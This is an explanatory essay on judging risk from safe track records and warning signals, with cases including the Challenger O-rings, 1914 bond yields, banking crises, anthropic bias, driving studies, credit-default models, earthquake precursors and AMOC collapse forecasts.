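Twenty-four space shuttle flights had returned safely before *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. For 24 safe flights, the upper bound on the risk of disaster is about 12% per flight, or roughly one disaster in every eight or nine flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. A record of safe flights would need to include about 300,000 flights to support that figure.

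The record also contained near misses. The O-rings in these joints had suffered heat damage on seven flights, and because all seven returned safely, managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong with the design. He compared relying on the earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

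The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was below freezing, while the coldest earlier launch had taken place with the joints at 53°F (12°C). The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay. The discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged rings, and there seemed to be no clear pattern because some of those flights had been warm and others cool. The commission later added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, 3 had damaged rings, as did all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

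In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first figure is rough because it extends a curve to more than 20 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But anyone arguing that it was safe to launch had to extrapolate just as far, and the only trend in the data was towards greater risk at lower temperatures.

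### Bond prices in July 1914

By the summer of 1914, investors in London had also seen a run of near misses. LBMA's *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* recounts that the Balkans had a crisis in each of the previous three summers and that diplomats defused every one. On 28 June an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo.

*Earning from History* (Ferguson, 2008) examines government bond yields before and after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, and it rises when investors grow afraid and sell. The British yield was 3.33% two days before the assassination and had fallen to 3.29% by 17 July. The Russian yield was 4.13% in every weekly figure from 5 June to 24 July. Only Austrian yields rose noticeably.

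Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914. *Saving the City*, in the London Review of Books, reports that shares in the mining company Rio Tinto fell by 24% between 20 and 30 July. The yield on British government bonds reached 3.55% on 31 July, the day the London Stock Exchange closed, and the exchange did not reopen until January. Investors who waited for the ultimatum before selling had about a week, and most of them were trying to sell at the same time.

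Ferguson argues that the war can't have been very probable beforehand, because these well-informed people would have seen it coming. He considers this a serious objection to histories in which the war looks almost inevitable. But bond prices may not settle the question. Yields would also have stayed low if investors had thought a war fairly likely but expected it to be short, and Ferguson himself notes that the illusion of a short war was common in the financial world. He concludes that people knew a great war was possible but had no basis for estimating its probability.

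Three defused crises gave little reason for reassurance. The 3/n approximation is too crude for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that a crisis leads to war. Even if all Balkan crises were alike, the record could not rule out a better than even chance that the next one would lead to war.

Investors reacted faster to the threat of the Second World War. German bonds sold off in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in 1933, and by the autumn of 1938 *The Economist* wrote that few people in the City could have overlooked the strong possibility of war. Ferguson suggests, more tentatively, that a world war stops affecting investors' behaviour after about 25 years.

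### When calm adds to the danger

The turkey learned very little from its quiet days. In banking, quiet may itself be a bad sign, because people borrow and lend more when markets seem safe. The economist Hyman Minsky summed this up as "stability is destabilizing". Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on records from 60 countries, going back as far as 1800 and covering 259 banking crises. They measured each country's volatility, meaning how much its monthly stock market returns varied over a year, and compared it with the country's own slowly changing trend.

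After allowing for other factors such as inflation and government debt, Danielsson and colleagues found that long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was strongest when they averaged over the previous five years. Each percentage point by which volatility fell below its trend then raised the probability of a crisis by about one percentage point, compared with 0.64 points when they used one year. They think people need several calm years to change their expectations and build up debts. Where data were available, they also found that lending and banks' borrowing rose after calm periods, as expected from Minsky's idea.

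Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, a prediction based only on low volatility would rank the crisis year as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. This would help a regulator, but most calm spells will not end in a crisis the next year, because a typical developed country has a banking crisis only about once in 37 years.

The result also depends on the sample. Danielsson and colleagues found no link before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 developed countries between 1967 and 2006, using either of two lists of crises. They attribute this second result to the small number of crises in that sample, which is reasonable, but it means the finding relies on pooling very different countries and periods.

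Countries that had gone five years without a banking crisis were slightly more likely to have one than countries that had suffered one in that time, perhaps because people in the second group were still being careful.

### Records that only survivors can keep

No living chicken has had its neck wrung, since that would have killed it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that humanity is in a similar position, because if a catastrophe had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to find traces of it. Estimates of the rate of such catastrophes based on Earth's history will therefore tend to be too low.

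In their simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period of the past, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it does. Given that humans exist now, the probability that there was a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability P that a catastrophe strikes a planet is 50%, and the probability Q that people survive it is 10%. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe strikes 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets that escaped, so 550 planets have people on them, and only 1 in 11 of these has a catastrophe in its past. If people on these planets took this as the true rate, their estimate would be about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit, and a clean record becomes worthless as evidence about catastrophes that nobody survives.

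The argument applies best to dangers such as huge volcanic eruptions, whose frequency geologists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that it matters less for asteroids, because astronomers can count them directly. A chicken could similarly learn about its own risk by watching what happens to other chickens.

They also criticise a well-known 1983 argument by Hut and Rees that particle accelerators could not make empty space collapse into a different state. Hut and Rees reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with far more energy for billions of years without causing such a collapse. But nobody would have survived to observe one. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by using the date of Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. Earth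 formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that the rate is below one in a billion per year.

A more basic objection is that survival may itself be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. Although the prisoner could not have observed being dead, he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Elliott Sober, another philosopher, has argued instead that the prisoner can't use his survival as evidence, because he was bound to observe it if he observed anything.

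If Leslie is right that human survival counts as evidence, the bias disappears from estimates of the rate. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance that humans survive one. The chance that humans exist is then 1 − P + PQ, and the chance that their record is clean, given that they exist, is (1 − P) / (1 − P + PQ). Multiplying the two gives 1 − P, the chance of a clean record without any selection. Suppose that Q is 10% and that P is either 50% or 5%, with both values equally likely at first. A clean record lowers the credence in the higher rate from 50% to 34% if survival counts as evidence, but only to 48% if it doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about whether it does, so the size of the correction is also unsettled.

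Others doubt that the bias makes much practical difference. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. They tested several models of survivorship bias and found it unlikely to affect these limits, which also agree with how long other mammal species last. But the limits don't apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases, which our ancestors never faced.

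### Warnings that came to nothing

A long record without harm often includes warnings that harm was coming. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

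Each warning was about a dose that nobody had tried, so the earlier results could not refute it. The doctor had also said only that the patient might die. If a forecaster correctly gives a danger a 2% chance each time, no harm will follow about 49 out of 50 warnings. Someone who starts out thinking that a 2% risk at every step is as likely as no risk at all would need to see nearly 150 safe steps before the probability they give to the 2% risk fell to 5%.

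Alexander admits he made the patient's mistake. In 2024 he dismissed worries about President Biden's mental decline because similar worries in 2020 and 2022 had seemed unfounded. But he puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4% a year, so after two years without checking he should have allowed for a chance of about 8%. The earlier false alarms were evidence about Biden's health in those years and did not reduce the risk that he would decline later.

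Some failed warnings should make people think the danger is less likely, though. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who warns before every election that one party will set up a dictatorship if it wins. Suppose she puts the chance at 90% and you think it is close to zero. If you trust her judgment as much as your own, you might settle on 45%. If the party then wins three times and no dictatorship follows, your estimate should drop to about 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, three uneventful terms would give you almost no reason to trust her less.

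Alexander also points out that the danger in Penny's case doesn't have to grow from one election to the next, whereas a drug must become toxic at some dose, so the risk rises as the patient takes more. He thinks AI is like the drug. He argues that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous at any level of ability, so it is worth checking again each time the systems improve. He was replying to critics of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, who had argued that people worried about smaller models which then proved harmless.

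Someone who doubts that danger rises with capability can reasonably count each harmless model against the people who warned about it, especially if they gave high probabilities. Even someone who accepts that it does should ask whether the warnings were specific. If the doctor had predicted liver damage at 250 mg and the patient's liver was fine, that would be evidence against the doctor's theory of how the drug does harm, even though some dose would still be fatal.

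People do not always ignore warnings after a false alarm. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that Dow and Cutter found no evidence that people who had been through the first scare were less willing to evacuate for the second.

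## Events whose causes form at the last moment

The butcher knew when the turkey would die, although the turkey could not have predicted it from its own experience. Before a car crash, there may be nobody who knows it is coming, because some of its causes may not exist until the last few seconds.

### The last seconds before a crash

In the 100-Car study, a naturalistic driving study, researchers fitted cameras and sensors to 100 vehicles and recorded people's everyday driving for more than a year, including the moments just before crashes. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Study cell phones biggest distraction to drivers* (2006), the 241 drivers had 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 critical incidents. Virginia Tech (2006), whose transport institute took part in the study, reported that nearly 80% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes involved some form of inattention, such as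 phone use or drowsiness, in the three seconds beforehand. Some of the crashes were minor, because the study counted any physical contact, and even a tyre hitting a kerb at more than 35 miles an hour, according to NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

Inattention is a weaker warning sign than the 80% figure makes it look, because drivers are also inattentive at times when nothing goes wrong. Crashes made up about 10% of all crashes and near-crashes combined, and about 12% of those that involved inattention. So even once a dangerous situation had begun, knowing that the driver had looked away would barely have helped an observer predict whether it would end in a crash.

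A much larger successor study monitored more than 3,500 people for several months (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018, *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes*). Dingus, Guo and colleagues analysed 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*. Likelier, a website about everyday risks, quotes their finding that distraction played a part in 68.3% of crashes and doubled the risk compared with "model driving" (driving while alert, attentive and sober).

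Doubling a very small risk still leaves a very small risk. If an attentive driver has a one in a million chance of a collision in the next few seconds, a distracted one has a chance of about two in a million. A passenger who notices the distraction has good reason to object, but a collision is still too unlikely to brace for. A crash usually requires something else to go wrong in the same few seconds, such as the car in front braking hard.

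Some causes of crashes last longer than a glance. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that driving well above the speed limit makes a crash about 13 times as likely. If a trip normally carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, speeding all the way would raise it to about 1 in 770. Risk also differs between drivers. In the 100-Car study, 7% of drivers had no crashes, near-crashes or incidents, while the worst 7% each had at least three crashes or minor collisions in a year. An insurer could use such records to identify drivers who are likely to crash, but not to predict when they will crash.

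### Predictable and totally inaccessible times

Mathematicians have an exact way to describe an event that arrives without notice, and it depends on what a particular observer knows at each moment. Suppose you are waiting for a thermometer in a cooling pond to reach zero. It has to read one degree first, then half a degree, then a tenth, even if the pond warms up again in between, and you can recognise each of these moments when it comes. A time is predictable for you if some sequence of earlier moments like these closes in on it.

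By contrast, a radioactive atom that is about to decay looks exactly like one that isn't, so the most anyone can give is a hazard rate. Mathematicians call such a time totally inaccessible. Under the definition in Duffie and Lando's *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (2001), any sequence of recognisable moments has zero chance of converging on the event from before.

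The timing of some events fits neither description. A company whose value usually drifts but occasionally jumps may decline visibly into bankruptcy or go bankrupt suddenly.

"Predictable" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. An event can be predictable even if nobody knows its date in advance or the notice is too short to be a usable warning. The pond, for example, might lose its last half a degree in a minute.

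### One bankruptcy, two observers

Duffie and Lando used these ideas to study company bonds. In their model, the value of a firm's assets changes continuously and at random. The owners always know this value and close the firm when it falls to a certain level. Bondholders know that level but can't observe the value directly. They see only occasional accounting reports, which contain random errors, and whether the firm is still in business.

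In the worked example, the firm defaults if its assets fall to 78. An exact report a year ago put them at 86.3, and so does the latest report. The chance of default within the next year is about 2.9% if the latest report is also exact, but about 6.7% if it has a typical error of 10%, because the assets may then be much closer to 78 than reported.

The difference is far greater over short periods. The assets in this example typically move by about 0.7% in a week. Owners who see that the assets are worth 86.3 can be sure the firm will survive the week, since default would take a fall about fifteen times the typical move. For bondholders who have only the noisy report, Duffie and Lando's formula gives a hazard rate of about 4.4% a year, or roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of default in the coming week.

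If the firm fails, the owners will have watched its assets fall past 80, then 79, then 78.5, so the default is predictable to them. It is totally inaccessible to the bondholders, whose best information until the day the firm closes is a hazard rate.

### A walk towards a barrier

A simple random walk shows where the bondholders' hazard rate comes from. Suppose a firm stands some whole number of steps above failure. Each day it moves up or down one step with equal chance, and it fails if it reaches zero. The manager can see which step it is on. If it is on step 3, the manager knows it can't fail in the next two days. If it is on step 1, the chance it fails tomorrow is 50%.

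An investor knows only that the firm is equally likely to be on any step from 1 to 5. It can fail tomorrow only if it is on step 1, so the investor's credence in failure tomorrow is

1/5 × 1/2 = 10%

This is the average of the credences the manager might have, which are 50% one time in five and zero otherwise. If the firm survives the first day, the investor can recalculate how likely it is to be on each step. The risk is then 5.6% for the second day and, if the firm survives again, 5.9% for the third. If the firm fails on the third day, the investor's credence jumps from about 6% to 100%, and the manager's from 50% to 100%.

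The manager's remaining surprise comes from the size of the steps. Suppose the firm instead moves a hundred times as often, in steps a tenth as long, which keeps its overall variability the same. The manager then sees it fall through many more levels before it fails. Given what the investor knows, the firm is about a hundred times less likely to be on the lowest step. That step is a tenth as wide, and the probability density there is also about a tenth as high, because a firm that had come so close would probably have failed already. But the firm moves a hundred times as often, so the investor's daily risk stays about the same.

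As the steps shrink towards zero, the investor's hazard rate approaches the formula that Duffie and Lando prove for their model:

hazard rate = ½ × σ² × f′(0)

Here σ measures how much the firm's position varies, and f′(0) is how steeply the investor's probability density rises just above the point of failure. The manager knows exactly how far the firm is above that point, so the same calculation gives a hazard rate of zero for the manager.

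### What the market doesn't see

A default can also surprise the market when the accounts contain no errors but leave things out. In the model of Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues (2004), in *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information*, managers see exactly how much cash the firm has, while the market sees little more than whether the balance is negative and for how long. Once the firm has been in the red long enough to be at risk of default, the market's hazard rate is

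1 / (2 × time in the red)

A firm that has been in the red for six months has about a 7% chance of defaulting in the next month, and this falls to about 2% after two years. Cetin and colleagues suggest that a firm that has survived this long is more likely to recover. They add that a firm may deliberately obscure its true value, citing Enron as an example.

Jarrow and Protter, in *Structural versus Reduced-Form Models*, use this to explain a split among credit models. Some treat default as the moment a firm's value hits a barrier, and usually assume the modeller knows everything the manager knows. Others start from a hazard rate and assume the modeller knows only what the market knows. Jarrow and Protter recommend the second kind for pricing bonds, because prices depend on what the market can observe.

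Real bond prices often drop sharply around the time of a default, as Duffie and Lando note. If investors could see a firm's assets approaching the default barrier, the price would already have fallen to the bond's value in default. So the sharp drops suggest that investors don't see defaults coming. The drops don't show whether managers do, because a sudden loss that surprised everyone would also make the price drop.

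Whether an event comes without warning therefore depends on the observer as well as the event. A driver may see a lorry swerve one second before a crash, while a passenger in the lorry may have seen its driver reach for the phone three seconds earlier. Better information can give earlier warning only if there is an earlier sign to observe, and as far as physicists know, the atom gives none.

### The search for an earthquake precursor

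It is less clear what a perfectly informed observer would see before an earthquake. Strain builds up in a fault over decades or centuries, but there may be no detectable change in the last few hours. Many seismologists have long argued that there is none, according to Scientific American.

Laboratory experiments suggest that large earthquakes might start with a phase of slow slip. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, explain that experimental faults consistently slip slowly and then speed up before they rupture. This phase lasts only about a millionth of a second in the laboratory, but it could last far longer on a real fault, which is much less uniform.

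In 2023 Bletery and Nocquet published a search for this slow slip in satellite positioning data. They collected 3,026 GPS records, with a position every five minutes, from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip where the earthquake later started. They then measured how well the actual movement matched and added up the results for all the stations, giving more weight to stations with less noise or a larger expected movement. Any slip before a single earthquake would be too small to see in this data, but they hoped that random errors would cancel out across 90 earthquakes.

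The total rose during roughly the last two hours. Its average over the final 1 hour 50 minutes was 1.82 times the highest average over any equally long period in the preceding 46 hours. The same analysis at 100,000 random times gave a ratio that high in only 0.3% of cases.

Within a week, Bradley and Hubbard (2023) argued that the two-hour rise came from noise. GPS stations in the same region share some errors, such as those caused by a slightly wrong calculation of a satellite's orbit, and these don't cancel out when you add the stations' data together. Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reports that the rise disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard removed the shared noise. They also produced a similar rise using only noise from distant stations.

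Bletery and Nocquet checked this and agreed that the rise disappears, but they argued that the correction could also remove a real signal. When they added an artificial precursor to real noise from a day earlier and applied the correction, the precursor disappeared. This shows that the correction can fail, but it is not a strong defence, because with noise from other periods the correction usually made the artificial precursor easier to see.

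They had better evidence from location and direction. The rise was strongest when they assumed the slip began where the earthquake later did, and it weakened if they changed the assumed direction of slip by more than 30 degrees. When they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake, only 6.5% of the shuffles gave a rise as strong as the one observed. But the typical shuffle still gave a ratio of 1.23, and they accept that a significant part of the signal may be shared noise. Even if a real precursor were certain to produce such a rise, the 6.5% figure implies a likelihood ratio of only about 15, which is modest support for something seismologists have sought for decades.

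Much of the signal also comes from a few earthquakes. It weakens greatly without the three that contribute most, although these are among the best recorded. When Bletery and Nocquet added newer earthquakes, for a total of 109, the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1, but another of their measures, the number of consecutive increases at the end of the record, became much weaker.

### A false precursor in Turkey

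Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the same method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck southern Turkey in February 2023. At first they found a precursor at 24 stations. The signal accelerated for several hours, and the ratio was 3.67, higher than for any of 192 randomly chosen times. The signal was strongest where the earthquake started, and it remained after they removed shared noise.

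But the earthquake had struck at 1:17 am Universal Time. Analysts usually process GPS data one day at a time, and the satellite orbit and clock data they rely on can change abruptly at midnight. When Wang and colleagues processed the two days before the earthquake as one continuous record, the precursor disappeared.

The result concerns only one earthquake, and most earthquakes don't happen just after midnight Universal Time, so it doesn't explain all of Bletery and Nocquet's signal. But the false precursor passed several of the checks they rely on, including those for timing and location, so passing those checks is weaker evidence of a real precursor than it seemed.

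People have mistaken noise for a precursor in other kinds of data too. *Assessment of a claimed ultra low frequency electromagnetic ULFEM earthquake precursor*, a study on the USGS website, examined electromagnetic pulses that had been said to become more frequent before earthquakes. The pulses were most common during the hours when people were most active, which suggests they came from nearby human activity.

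As of 2026, researchers don't know whether large earthquakes have a two-hour precursor, and the case for one is weaker than it looked in 2023. Bletery and Nocquet themselves say their tests don't prove it exists. They want other groups to process the GPS data independently, and they expect records of future earthquakes to settle the question eventually.

### No precursor, or none that anyone can measure

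A search that finds no precursor shows only that any precursor was too small for the instruments to detect. For example, Bletery and Nocquet cite a study by Hirose and colleagues, who searched records of ground tilt for slow slip before the 2011 earthquake off Japan. They found none, so any slip was equivalent to an earthquake of less than magnitude 6.4. The average precursor that Bletery and Nocquet propose would be equivalent to about magnitude 6.3, so a precursor of that size could just have escaped detection.

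Even a real precursor might be useless as a warning. The geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, quoted in SciTechDaily, doubts that anyone could measure this slip accurately enough before an individual earthquake, and says it is unclear whether such slip is particularly associated with large earthquakes. If it often happens with no earthquake afterwards, detecting it would have a low likelihood ratio as evidence that an earthquake is coming.

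Suppose, generously, that a city could detect the precursor before every large earthquake, and that noise produced a similar signal in only 0.3% of two-hour periods. If the city has a large earthquake every fifty years, about 219,000 such periods pass between one and the next. The city would have about 650 false alarms for each real one, or 13 a year. Residents might tolerate that if an alarm only meant stopping the trains, but not if they had to leave their homes each time.

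People living near a fault today get no warning before a large earthquake begins, whether or not a precursor exists. Whether one exists matters more to those deciding what research to fund. If faults slip for two hours before they rupture, better instruments might eventually detect the slip in time for people to leave unsafe buildings. But some seismologists think that a large earthquake begins like a small one and becomes large only because the rupture happens not to stop. If they are right, even perfect instruments could not identify a large earthquake before it began, and the earliest warning would be an alert sent while the fault was breaking.

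## Dangers that build up unseen: thresholds, growth and delay

A fault can store strain for a century while the ground above it looks unchanged. Many other dangers grow for a long time before they hurt anyone. People who watch only the outcome, such as the number of fish in a lake or patients in a hospital, may see nothing wrong until very late.

### A ball in a flattening valley

The state of a system, such as the number of fish in a lake, can be represented by the position of a ball in a valley. The shape of the valley represents the conditions, such as how heavily people fish. Gusts of wind keep pushing the ball a little way up the sides, and it keeps rolling back to the bottom. Over a ridge on one side is a second valley, which represents a lake with hardly any fish.

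A fish population can be compared to a ball resting in a valley, with a ridge between it and a second valley where fish are scarce. If people fish a little more each year, the first valley becomes shallower and the ridge lower. At the threshold the first valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the second. Until then the ball stays near the bottom of the first valley, so someone counting the fish may notice little change. After the collapse, fishing slightly less won't bring the fish back, because the ball is now in a different valley. Fishing has to fall well below the level at which the population collapsed.

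*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 paper by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, explained that a system can recover more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a threshold. Similarly, a ball pushed from the bottom of a steep valley rolls back quickly, but in a flatter valley it takes longer. Mathematicians call this critical slowing down. In models with this kind of threshold, the speed of recovery falls smoothly to zero as the threshold gets nearer, and the fall usually starts far from the threshold.

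An experimenter could give a system a small, harmless push and time its recovery. This is impractical for most natural systems, but weather and chance push them all the time, and slower recovery changes how they fluctuate. Let y be the ball's distance from the bottom of the valley and λ its recovery rate. In each unit of time the distance shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ), and then a new random shock arrives, with standard deviation σ:

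next y = e^(−λ) × present y + new shock

The correlation between one measurement and the next, called the autocorrelation, is therefore e^(−λ). The variance V follows from the same equation. As long as conditions hold steady, V is the same at every step, so what remains of the old variance plus the contribution of the new shock must equal V:

V = e^(−2λ) × V + σ², which means V = σ² / (1 − e^(−2λ))

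With λ = 1, the autocorrelation is 0.37 and the variance is about 1.2σ². With λ = 0.1, they are 0.90 and about 5.5σ². The shocks are the same size in both cases, but with the smaller λ the ball typically strays more than twice as far from the bottom, because it has hardly recovered from one shock when the next arrives.

Variance can also rise for a harmless reason. If the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even though the valley has not changed. The autocorrelation would stay the same in that case, so researchers usually check both.

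### A lake full of bass

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more the next summer. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held roughly 1,300 young bass. By mid-August 2010, small fish had become about as scarce as in a neighbouring lake that the researchers had left alone, where bass already dominated.

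They looked for the signals in daily measurements of chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains. For much of July 2009, the recovery rate over the previous 28 days was close to zero and the autocorrelation was close to 1. The variance was high for most of that year, at times far higher than in the neighbouring lake. Both lakes had the same weather, so weather is an unlikely explanation.

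The signals therefore appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. But the lake's food web was already reorganising by then, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass would have stopped it. The experiment supports the theory but does not show that the signals would have been a usable warning. The conditions also made the signals easier to detect, since the change was slow, the measurements were frequent and there was a second lake for comparison. A manager with one lake and a few samples a year would find them much harder to spot.

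### Shifts without slowing, and slowing without a shift

A strong enough gust can throw the ball over the ridge while the valley is still deep. Because the valley has not changed, the ball's recovery from small pushes does not slow beforehand, and the shift is as sudden as the events in the previous section.

Warning signals can also fail when conditions change fast. Lohmann (2026) explains in *Predicting tipping points* that if the whole valley moves sideways quickly enough, the ball lags behind and ends up on the wrong side of the ridge, even though the valley stayed deep enough to hold it. If the valley instead flattens quickly, the warning may come after the threshold has passed. In one of Lohmann's simulations, conditions worsen steadily and pass the threshold halfway through. Across 10,000 runs, the variance rises sharply only long after that point, just before the system shifts. Someone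 with a single record would see even less, because they must first subtract the underlying trend, which removes part of the signal.

Systems can also recover more slowly from disturbances without then shifting to a new state. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed cases of slowing without a shift and of shifts without slowing. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals can also precede a change that is steep but easy to reverse. Slowing recovery is therefore evidence that something is losing stability, but not that a catastrophe will follow. If observers detect no slowing, they can rule out only a slow approach to a threshold, and only if they measured the right thing for long enough.

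### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test these signals on records of past collapses, such as abrupt changes in ancient climates. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed how this can mislead researchers in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated animal populations that stay at a healthy size unless they fall below a certain number, after which they die out. The conditions never changed, so no population was approaching the kind of threshold the signals should detect. Random runs of births and deaths still wiped out 266 of them.

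Boettiger and Hastings checked the data from just before each of these collapses for rising variance and autocorrelation. Many of the populations that collapsed showed a much stronger rise than those that survived under identical conditions. A researcher with only the records of the collapsed populations would have concluded that the environment was deteriorating.

This is because a ball can cross a steep ridge by luck only if it gets there quickly, through an unusual run of pushes in the same direction. Such a run appears in the data as high autocorrelation, and the long excursion raises the variance. The signal was misleading even though these populations did collapse, because when a forecaster would have seen it, each population was still under a strong pull back to its normal size and would probably have recovered.

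The paper's title refers to a 1968 California court case. A prosecutor argued that fewer than 1 in 12 million people would match a description of the culprit, and the lower court convicted a man who did. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict because, in a population of millions, several innocent people might match. Similarly, a chance collapse is very rare in any one system, but someone who searches history for collapses may well find some that happened by chance. Judging systems from those cases is like judging drivers' beliefs from a sample of drivers who have just crashed.

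To work out a likelihood ratio for the signal, researchers also need to know how often it appears in systems that stay stable. Experiments can measure this if they run many copies of the same system and count them all, including those that survive. A narrower test also helps. When Boettiger and Hastings fitted a specific model of an approaching threshold to the 266 records, it gave no false alarms, though they warn that this method may have its own biases.

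### Dating a collapse in the Atlantic

The best-known use of slowing recovery is a forecast about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south. It keeps Europe's climate mild. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salty surface water, making it less dense, so less of it sinks. A weaker current then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. Because of this feedback, many oceanographers suspect that the circulation would collapse beyond some threshold.

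Scientists have measured the current continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, after correcting for global warming. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows and found that both rose above their earlier range in about 1970 and stayed there. To calculate when conditions would reach the threshold, they fitted a model of a flattening valley to the record and assumed that conditions were moving towards the threshold at a constant speed.

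Their estimate was 2057. The published version gives a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095, while a draft from a few months earlier gave 2034 to 2128. These intervals allow for chance fluctuations in the data, but not for the possibility that the temperatures are a poor stand-in for the current, or that there is no threshold.

Even if the model is right, the values that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted in their draft leave only about 30 years in which someone could detect the danger and still make use of the date. A 50-year window can't reliably detect the rise in variance until about 47 years before the threshold. From about 16 years before it, a random shock is so likely to cause the collapse early that the Ditlevsens no longer consider the signal relevant.

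Some critics think the signals come from how people collected the data. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) examines a study by Niklas Boers that had found warning signs in eight indirect measures of the current. Ocean measurements were very sparse before the 1950s, and default values fill the gaps. As real measurements replaced those values, the variance rose regardless of what the ocean was doing. Climate models with no warning signal also produced an apparent one when the critics sampled them in the same patchy way. Anyone else using ocean records that go back to the nineteenth century has to rule out the same problem.

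Simulations suggest that a century and a half of data may be too little to warn of a collapse. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead in a test on 50,000 simulated collapses. A forecast for 2057 is much closer, so this result doesn't refute it. But the current's strength also looked much the same in runs that collapsed and runs that didn't until shortly before the end.

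Other researchers have looked for a signal with a clearer physical meaning. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse and found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum beforehand. They think reconstructions of the real ocean suggest that the circulation is heading the same way. In their simulation, the classical signals depended on the period analysed. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) gives 2050 as its estimate for the collapse, with a range of 2037 to 2064, which is even earlier than Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's date.

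Research on the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) remains unsettled. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach different conclusions. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, suggests that the circulation may fail in stages, as water stops sinking in one region and then another. In his model, warning signals differ so much between measurements that it is hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when.

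Lohmann describes this as a "catch-22" in his 2026 paper. Researchers were drawn to slowing recovery because it should appear before many kinds of threshold, so they could use it without an accurate model of the ocean. But for the same reason, they can't tell from it which change is coming, and finding that out requires such a model.

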